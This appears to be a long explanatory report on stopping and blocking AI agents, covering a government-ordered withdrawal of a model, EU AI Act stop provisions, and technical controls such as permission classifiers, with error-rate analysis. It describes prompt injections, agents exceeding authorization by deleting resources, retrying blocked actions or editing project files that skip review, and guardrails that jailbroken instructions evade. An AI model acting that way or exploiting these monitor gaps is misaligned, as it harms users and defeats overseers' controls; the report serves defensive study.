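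The database's most important limit is that it records things that went wrong, and a harm that a control prevents usually leaves nothing to report. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 harmful actions and a control blocks 9,900 of them. The other 100 make the news, and companies later withdraw 20 of the systems responsible. A database built from that news would contain 100 incidents and 20 stops, none of them made by a technical control, even though the control had prevented 99% of the harmful actions.

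The small number of technical cut-offs therefore cannot show that blocking is ineffective. In addition, the study examines what stopped whole systems, whereas a blocking control can refuse one action and let the agent continue. The effect of legal powers is underreported in the same way, because when a company drops a dangerous product for fear of an injunction, there is no incident to record.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

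In June 2026 the US government got an AI model taken offline within hours. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9. It shared an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected cybersecurity partners could use, but had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers found a way around some of these safeguards, and Amazon told the administration on the evening of June 11.

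Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day. At 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source close to the company. Anthropic did not, and a formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

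The directive used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable came back on July 1, 19 days after the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and other early users. These users had done nothing wrong, and the order was not aimed at most of those in the United States.

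Perez's first question was easy to answer here because one company ran the model and could switch it off. A similar order would achieve much less against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The evidence was harder to settle. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the bypass had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident, and that nothing would have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access.

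Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process for doing so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, likewise thinks the White House needs the power to take a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency, but he argues that there was no real bypass in this case. Nobody has shown that the disputed bypass caused any harm. The order clearly burdened users, and it is unknown whether it prevented any harm.

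The government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. Even so, the filter is a much smaller restriction than the order, which had stopped all use of the system.

### Stopping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act provides in advance for stopping high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider, normally the system's maker, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or stop it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization using the system, to suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also promptly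 inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

An employer whose recruitment agent began rejecting qualified applicants would need both a working stop button and the judgment to know when to use it. Article 26 would require that employer to stop using the agent, but other employers could keep using it until they noticed the problem or an authority intervened. Perez points out that public authorities are not allowed to press the stop button themselves. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply.

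Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review reports that the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a 2028 deadline for many systems built into regulated products. Until then, an employer may still build or use a stop button, but these two articles do not require it.

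Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Act's transparency duties did take effect on August 2. These are the main duties for ordinary coding agents, but they require disclosure rather than a way to stop the system. The European Commission can also now require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is the closest European equivalent to the Fable order, and it is at least based on a law written for AI.

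The United States has no law that lets officials order an AI system stopped while it is causing harm. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop a system. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam requires developers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to intervene after certain incidents.

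Perez would go further and let an agency give emergency orders to cloud providers and others whose services an agent depends on. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons and expire after a short time unless renewed. He would also require these companies to maintain a working way to stop an agent.

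## How a control decides whether to block an action

A blocking control has to decide whether to block an action when the AI agent proposes it, using only the information it has at that point. A legal order to stop the agent comes later, after somebody has noticed the harm and persuaded a judge or an official to act.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out storage that the staging environment no longer needs, and the agent proposes to delete a cloud storage volume. The volume may hold old test data, which the developer meant to delete, or live customer records. Access limits, fixed rules, checks on origin, classifiers, approval prompts and delays would each handle this command differently, mainly because they depend on different information.

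### Limits on access

The simplest protection is to give the agent credentials that cannot delete volumes. The cloud service then rejects a command to delete one without anyone judging whether the deletion is wise, and nothing the agent writes can change the result. Abdelwahab describes a newer way of connecting AI tools to Railway that follows this principle. The developer signs in through a browser and picks the projects the tool may access. The tool receives short-lived tokens, so no long-lasting token is left in a file for another agent to find.

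But a credential treats every deletion it covers alike. If the agent is given the permission it needs to delete old staging volumes, it can also delete the staging volume that a colleague is using.

### Fixed rules

Fixed rules can distinguish between commands that the same credential allows. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial service that checks every request passing through its gateway against rules that developers write. The rules cover who is making the request, which tool it uses and with what parameters. A rule might permit deletions only in staging. Rules can also depend on earlier events in the session, for instance by requiring approval before a money transfer or stopping an action after it has run a set number of times.

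It is hard to write one set of rules for every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sending an email, which is legitimate if the user asked the agent to email Alice an update but suspicious if the user asked only for a summary of unread messages. Its system has a language model write a list of permitted calls for each task, and blocks any call that is not on the list. The model can propose changes to the list as the agent learns more. A separate program uses logic to check whether each change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Narrower permissions apply at once, while wider ones need approval. If the list for the storage task covered only looking at volumes, adding a deletion would widen it, so someone would have to approve the change. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, only 6% of changes needed approval.

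Rules can also miss a command written in an unexpected way. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that a rule for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, does not catch the command if an option is placed between the two words. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with a general-purpose web request, so a rule covering only the delete command in Railway's own command-line tool would have missed it.

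### Where the instruction and the data came from

An agent may propose a deletion because of something it read. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that an agent will follow them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements that address this. Instruction integrity requires every action to trace back to an instruction from the authenticated user. Data-flow integrity requires the system to mark sensitive data when the agent reads it and to block any call that would send that data somewhere unauthorized. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) connects such checks to information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

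If an outsider wrote "delete this volume" in a support ticket, a control that checks where instructions come from should block the resulting command. The CaMeL system does this by planning the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so the ticket cannot add a deletion.

But tracing influence through a language model is difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that agents routinely paraphrase, summarize and translate what they read, so an attacker's idea can persist when the wording changes. Strict tracing can also stop legitimate work. *APPA* (2026) explains that an agent that has read untrusted data may be unable to take any later step that requires trusted data. In the storage task, that could happen as soon as the agent opened a list of unused volumes that anyone could edit.

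These checks also offer little protection when the agent itself comes up with the harmful action. Nobody had planted an instruction in the PocketOS case, so a check that looked only for outside influence would have found none.

### Classifiers, prompts and delays

A classifier is a model that sorts actions into allowed and refused. It can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a script that assembles a delete command from harmless-looking pieces. It can also be inconsistent. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code's classifier the same 24 unauthorized actions three times, and it wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

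An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user, who knows best what they wanted. But the prompt has to describe the action in terms the user can judge. The command in the PocketOS case identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so few people could have told whether it was staging or production. A more useful prompt would give the volume's name, its environment and when it was last used. Even then, users who see many prompts tend to stop reading them.

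Delaying the permanent effect of an action leaves time to reverse it. Since November 2025, Amazon's cloud customers have been able to keep deleted volumes in a recycle bin for a period they choose, according to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025). Customers pay the normal storage price for a volume while it is in the bin, and a recovered volume keeps its permissions and encryption. The developer in the example could let the agent delete the volume and recover it the next day if the deletion was a mistake. A delay also makes errors by the other controls less harmful.

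### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code combines several of these controls. In manual mode, it asks the user before running most commands, while in auto mode a classifier decides whether to run them. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026 and explains its design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Many actions skip the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules and a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also allows most edits inside the project folder, because developers can review them with version control, which records changes to code. Some users have set very broad rules, such as one allowing any shell command, to avoid constant prompts. Auto mode suspends those rules because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage skip the classifier. Everything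 else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, requests to outside services, changes to files outside the project, and actions like the volume deletion.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage removes most false blocks but lets through a few dangerous actions that the first had caught. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

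Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They do not receive the agent's explanations, because a claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned" might affect the classifier's decision. They also do not receive tool outputs, which keeps hostile text in web pages away from the classifier. A separate scanner checks those outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about any it finds.

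As a result, the classifier has less information about the target. If the developer never named a volume, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the volume's identifier by a proper search or made it up. Anthropic has since added some of the missing information. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code now checks for such changes and gives the classifier the result.

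The classifier's default rules, as Anthropic lists them, cover the volume deletion. They block the agent from deleting a resource that holds data if the agent did not create it in that session and the user did not name it. A general request to clear out unused storage would not be enough to allow the deletion. If the developer then wrote "delete the volume staging-test-2", the block would normally clear, but only for that deletion. Users cannot clear some blocks this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending code or secrets outside the organization. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

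When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent might then list the unused volumes and ask the developer which ones to delete. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

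When Claude Code runs unattended, it has nobody to ask. It originally ended such a run when it reached either limit. Now it keeps working, although the refused action stays blocked. A few false blocks no longer end a long job, but an agent that keeps trying also has more chances to get a harmful action approved by mistake.

### Agent-Sentry's three layers

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a system designed to stop prompt injections. It learns from records of an agent's earlier runs, and each of its layers handles only the actions that the previous one could not settle:

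1. A classifier looks at where each part of a command came from and which calls preceded it, and estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It allows the action below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upward and passes on the rest.
2. A fixed check allows the action if sensitive values, such as account numbers or file names, have appeared in earlier legitimate runs or come from trusted sources.
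3. A language model compares the action with the user's request and makes the final decision.

In the main test, the first layer settled 96.1% of decisions and 3.1% reached the language model. A request to "pay the bill from bills.txt" is one case that needs the language model. The account number looks suspicious because it is new and comes from a file, but the user asked for that bill to be paid. A request to delete the volume named in a cleanup file would raise the same difficulty.

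Unlike auto mode's classifier, Agent-Sentry's language model receives short excerpts of the untrusted text, marked as data. It checks them for instructions where a reader would expect only information. The excerpts give it more evidence, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic fake invoice containing the attacker's account number could still get through. A cleanup file to which somebody had quietly added the production volume could presumably get through too.

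### The blocking threshold

A control that estimates the probability of harm still needs a threshold above which it blocks. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *c* the cost of a false block, and *H* the loss from a harmful action that nobody can recover. Blocking costs *c* if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Allowing the action costs *H* if it was harmful, so its expected cost is *pH*. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* < *pH*, which rearranges to

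*p* > *c*/(*c* + *H*).

The dollar figures below are illustrative.

| Volume to be deleted | Cost of a false block | Unrecoverable loss | Block if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data, no backup | $5 | $10,000 | 0.05% |
| Live data, backup a day old | $5 | $500 | 1% |
| Live data, full backup | $5 | $10 | 33% |

If a deletion has a 2% chance of being a mistake, the control should block it when there is no backup and allow it when there is a full one. A reliable backup or delay therefore lets an agent work with far fewer interruptions.

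Agent-Sentry's lower cutoff of 0.33 happens to match the last row. Sequeira and colleagues chose it by dividing the range of probabilities into thirds, without considering what an action could destroy. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the first layer would allow a deletion with a 30% chance of being malicious, even if the data were worth $10,000.

Most importantly, the formula leaves out who bears each cost. It adds *c* and *H* as if the same person bore both, but the user suffers the delay from a false block, while the user's customers or a stranger may suffer the loss. A company that expected to bear only 1% of the $10,000 loss would treat *H* as $100 and block only above 4.8%, a threshold about 95 times too high. A company that had to pay for every loss but did not care about its users' time would make the opposite mistake and block any action with the slightest risk.

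The formula also leaves out the option of asking the user. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar threshold for handing a decision to a person. Suppose a prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention and the user always answers correctly. With $10,000 at stake and a false block costing $5, asking would be the cheapest choice whenever the probability of harm was between 0.005% and 90%. Users make mistakes, so the real range is narrower, but a control that can only allow or block will often do worse than one that can also ask. *CATWAY* (2026) gives a robot all three options, and assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe command and 2 to asking about it.

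The cost of a false block also varies. In auto mode, a refusal often leads only to a retry, because the agent finds another way to do the job. If the retry costs five cents, the threshold for the volume with a full backup falls from 33% to 0.5%.

In practice, nobody knows *p*. To tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.01% risk, a developer would need records of many thousands of similar deletions. *Act or Escalate?* shows that expected cost rises as a model's confidence moves above or below its true accuracy. For rare and very damaging actions, a fixed rule, such as requiring someone to confirm every deletion of a production volume, is probably safer than a threshold based on a guess.

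### Danger and lack of authorization

A command doesn't contain everything that determines the probability of harm. Deleting a volume destroys the same data whether or not the developer wanted it gone. A control can use the command and the volume's contents to assess how dangerous the deletion is, but it needs the developer's instructions to assess whether the deletion is authorized.

Anthropic tried a version of its classifier that read only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the version that does read the user's messages, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier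 treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

Yang and colleagues tested this more systematically. They gave 128 software maintenance tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything other than the targets the task permitted. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files. The agent proposed deleting files that belonged to someone else, and the control approved the action. When the researchers added to the request that only the user's own files could be deleted, the control blocked the same action.

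Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. After the researchers added one sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to change, the three controls' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False blocks fell too, because the controls could now recognize permitted actions.

When the rule was not stated, neither stronger models nor more facts about the target reliably helped. Codex's control missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Nine models that judged the same actions missed 58% of the out-of-scope ones at first, and 59% when they could also see the tools' output and details such as each target's owner. When the rule was stated, the same facts cut their miss rate from 9% to 1%. A colleague's ownership of a volume is a reason to block its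 deletion only if the developer's request did not cover colleagues' volumes.

These results probably overstate how much a sentence from a real user would help, because the sentences tested came from the benchmark's answer key. Users forget things, and many don't know in advance what an agent will come across. Calling a control mistaken for not enforcing a rule nobody had stated is also a little harsh.

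A clear statement of permission also affects what the agent proposes. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary requests with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Removing the passage raised the share of Claude Code's runs with an out-of-scope action from 0% to 17.1%. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the controls had none to block.

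A control may also approve an action that it has identified as unauthorized. Codex's control rates authorization and risk separately. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. The threshold formula can produce the same result, since it allows almost any action if the loss would be small enough. But a file's owner may object to a stranger's agent deleting it even if a backup exists.

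There may be no single company well placed to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether it was authorized. Railway could see that the PocketOS volume was in use, so a control there was better placed to detect the danger, but Railway could not see what the developer had asked the agent to do. The coding agent wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. It did have the developer's request, so a control in the agent was better placed to detect that nobody had asked for a deletion.

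The user's permission is also not always enough. If Andrew Bird had told his agent to remove another member from the gym's waitlist, a control that checked only his messages would have allowed the removal because he had asked for it. Only the gym's booking system could have checked whether he had the right to cancel someone else's place.

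## What detection before the act catches, misses and blocks by mistake

A blocking control's miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it refuses. Neither rate alone shows how well the control works, since a control that refused every action would have a miss rate of zero.

Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's classifier with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, and the classifier's misses fell from 10 of 24 unauthorized actions to 1. But the new model refused to answer every one of the 197 questions in the classifier's second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer, so these refusals accidentally became blocks. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

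A control that catches no unsafe actions can still score well if most of the actions it checks are safe. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that check agents' actions. On one benchmark made up mostly of safe actions, a general-purpose safety filter called Qwen3Guard judged about 71% of actions correctly but identified none of the unsafe ones.

### Anthropic's first tests of auto mode

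In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, from tests on three sets of actions:

- 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.
- 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorized. Auto mode missed 17%, or about nine.
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. Auto mode missed 5.7%.

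The false-block rate is fairly reliable, at least for Anthropic's own staff, because it comes from a large sample of real work. The 17% miss rate is much less certain. With only 52 overreaching actions in the set, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the classifier's first stage, which tends to make the results look better than they should. And the set contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it omits any overreach that nobody noticed.

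### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The test used 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things could match, and how much damage a mistake could do. Each had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to touch.

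An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were not permitted. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, a false-block rate of 19.8%.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the choice of tasks. Most commands in ordinary programming raise no question of permission. Their test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as jobs whose numbers differ by a few digits, and more than half of the agent's actions were unauthorized.

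The tests also defined a mistake differently. Anthropic's set contained actions that somebody had objected to. Ji and colleagues used a fixed policy that made an action unauthorized if any target had the wrong ticket number, owner or environment. A second model, Claude Opus, judged each action against the policy, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 judgments. Some requests left out part of the policy, for instance by asking about "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale job". Most of the unauthorized actions that Yang and colleagues recorded on the same tasks broke a rule the control had never received, so many of the 115 misses were probably failures to guess what the user wanted rather than to recognize danger.

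The classifier never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project folder. In the test environment, files in that folder held the lists of jobs and stored objects. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead, and all 51 unauthorized edits went through. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

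The 81% probably overstates how often this gap matters, because a real job list is usually stored on a server, where editing a project file would not change it. But any project that keeps live settings in ordinary files does have this gap.

Auto mode made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without permission checks and 42 with auto mode, a difference that could be due to chance. The classifier was more cautious where a mistake could do more damage, such as in production. There it caught 25% of unauthorized actions, compared with 12% elsewhere, but it also blocked 35% of permitted ones, compared with 9% elsewhere.

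### Later results

Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks with newer models and published their results in November. Claude Code's classifier blocked 37% of the permitted actions it reviewed and missed 54% of the unauthorized ones, down from 70% in April. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the agent proposed only 24 unauthorized actions this time. Codex's control missed 93% of the unauthorized actions, and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Both blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of unauthorized ones.

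The three agents proposed an unauthorized action in at most 3% of cases when the request named the target, but in 34% to 63% when it gave only a range of ticket numbers.

Anthropic later tested auto mode on more obvious dangers. In August 2026 it reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%, in a study that also tested human reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Apollo had not shown Anthropic.

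Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its latest models against prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's automatic review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate of attacks from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

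| Test of auto mode (2026) | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed | Harmless or permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: employees' real work | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, March: synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Ji and colleagues, April: all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, April: reviewed actions only | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
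| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, November: reviewed actions only | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

The rates vary far more with the kind of action than with the version of the classifier. Developers who give precise instructions for routine work can probably expect rates close to Anthropic's figures, but those who ask an agent to tidy up a system they share with colleagues should expect the classifier to miss many of the agent's mistakes.

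### Rare harm

In ordinary use most actions are harmless, so even a low false-block rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. Let *h* be the share of checked actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate. The share of blocks that stop a harmful action is

*h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*].

The true value of *h* is unknown. The table assumes three values and applies Anthropic's rates of 17% and 0.4% to 100,000 checked actions.

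| Assumed share of harmful actions | Harms caught | Harms missed | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, about five of every six blocks are mistakes. For half of the blocks to be correct, about 1 action in 200 would have to be harmful.

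Anthropic's two-stage design therefore makes sense. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With 1 harmful action in 1,000, it would catch about 10 more harms than the full classifier and block about 8,100 more harmless actions. Adding the second stage therefore means missing one more harm for roughly every 780 false blocks avoided. If a false block costs five cents for a retry, the second stage saves money when the average missed harm costs less than about $39. If each false block costs $5 of somebody's time, the limit rises to about $3,900. Using the first stage alone might be justified for an agent that can delete a company's database.

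The rarity of harmful actions also makes the miss rate hard to measure. To measure a miss rate of 17% to within five percentage points, a developer would need about 220 harmful actions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, finding that many would mean examining about 220,000 real actions. Zheng and colleagues instead generate artificial examples in pairs that begin identically but lead to different actions, one safe and one unsafe. These pairs are useful for training, but nobody can be sure that invented harms are as hard to spot as real ones.

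When attacks are rare, less precise controls raise even more false alarms for each real one. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that applied general monitoring rules to recorded runs on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If 1 run in 100 contained a successful attack, again an assumption, only about 1 alarm in 42 would be real. Blocking every flagged run would make the agent far less useful. The rules could still help to choose runs for a closer check, because they would rule out about 70% of all runs and still catch about 70% of successful attacks.

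### Long tasks

The more actions a task takes, the more likely at least one is blocked by mistake. If each of 100 harmless actions has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^100, or 33%. For 500 actions it is 87%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier that misclassifies a command once will often do so again. A team whose normal release process resembles something forbidden may run into the same false block every day, while another team never sees one. When errors cluster this way, fewer than 33% of tasks have a false block, but the affected tasks have several.

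About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but given the figures above, false blocks alone would produce that percentage if a typical session had 26 checked actions.

Misses also add up when an agent retries. If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of three attempts would be approved is 43%. Auto mode's limit of three refusals in a row is therefore a useful safeguard when somebody is there to respond.

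### How visible a harm is

Error rates differ greatly between kinds of harm, which an average across them doesn't show. The rate for each kind depends largely on where the evidence of harm is when the agent proposes the action.

| Where the evidence is | Example | What a control would need |
|---|---|---|
| In the action itself | Deleting a live database | The command and what it does |
| Spread over several actions | Moving a confidential file to a shared folder, then publishing a link | A record of earlier steps |
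| Outside what the control can read | Canceling a job that belongs to a colleague | Current, reliable facts from elsewhere |
| Not yet available | Job rejections that later prove to be biased | Results from many later cases |

Auto mode did best on harm that was visible in a single command, catching 89% of the clearly dangerous commands and 94% of the synthetic leaks. But a command's text doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs whatever cleanup steps a project's own files contain. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

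One study used 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked for also destroyed a file, and paired each with a version in which the same command was harmless. When auto mode checked the commands, with an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's own, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked them. A stricter checker that read the whole conversation reduced this to 17.6%, but it also blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless versions.

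Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this report with the user's request, and Caper keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Harm still occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, but Caper blocked only 1% of their harmless counterparts. When a model only predicted the command's effects, harm occurred in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but 61.8% of the harmless counterparts were still blocked.

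A trial run works only for actions whose effects can stay inside the copy, so it can't test sending an email. Caper would also miss a tool that did its damage only after approval.

Direct physical danger can be hard to detect when someone disguises it. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot 300 dangerous instructions, altered to get past safety checks. With no guardrail, 48% ended in the intended harm. EMBGuard, a model that screened the instructions, failed to intervene in 33% of cases, and 20% ended in harm. RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan against safety rules, failed to intervene in 82%, though 24% ended in harm.

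When EMBGuard also received the robot's camera image, its miss rate rose from 33% to 64%. The researchers suggest that the image diluted the warning signs in the text. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool outputs. Attackers also adapt to detectors, so error rates measured on accidents or old attacks can understate the risk from new ones.

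### Harm visible only across many actions

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder's contents. Each step is routine, but together they publish a confidential document. A control that checks only the last command has no basis for blocking the link.

Their system, DreamGuard, keeps a compact running summary of the task. Before each action, it estimates the chance of immediate harm and the risk that has built up over the task. It blocks the action when the immediate danger is high and holds it when the combined risk is high. Lin and colleagues trained it on recorded runs, marking the steps that led up to a harmful action as increasingly risky.

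DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of the long unsafe runs. In a separate test with live agents, it scored 73% for safety and 90% for usefulness. The second test is a better guide to practice, because a live agent can respond to an intervention by trying a different approach.

Early warnings also make it harder to tell a catch from a false block. Stopping the agent from moving the file may prevent a leak, but it also blocks an action that most users would have wanted. A control that tracks where the file came from could allow the move and block only the public link.

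### Harm that depends on facts elsewhere

The control sometimes lacks information that the agent has. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appeared in the results of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues tested whether nine models could detect unauthorized cancellations of this kind when told exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel. The models missed 60% of them when they were not given the search results, and 4% when they were.

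Facts can also change between the check and the action. An agent may read that a data file has passed validation and decide to release it, just before a colleague marks the file as faulty. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* reports tests of 16 database operations in which records were deliberately changed during this gap. One control blocked an operation if the record had changed at all since the agent read it. It stopped every unsafe operation in the main test, but it also blocked 80% of the cases in which the change was irrelevant to safety. Another control rechecked only the conditions relevant to safety, at the moment of writing to the database, and made neither kind of error.

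That control worked only for conditions its designers had listed. The researchers then tried five unlisted hazards, such as deleting a file that another job had just begun to use, and it blocked none of them. They showed that a further check could prevent that deletion if the job using the file and the agent deleting it both had to wait for the same lock. Such coordination is possible inside one company's database, but much harder when someone else holds the relevant information.

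Misleading web pages pose a different problem because the control may rely on the same false information as the agent. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) studied dark patterns, which are page designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. For example, a flower shop's website might preselect premium shipping or show a fake countdown to hurry the buyer. On 600 tasks on specially built websites, agents running models from 2024 and 2025 fell for the design in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. On versions of the pages without the deceptive element, the agents completed nearly every task.

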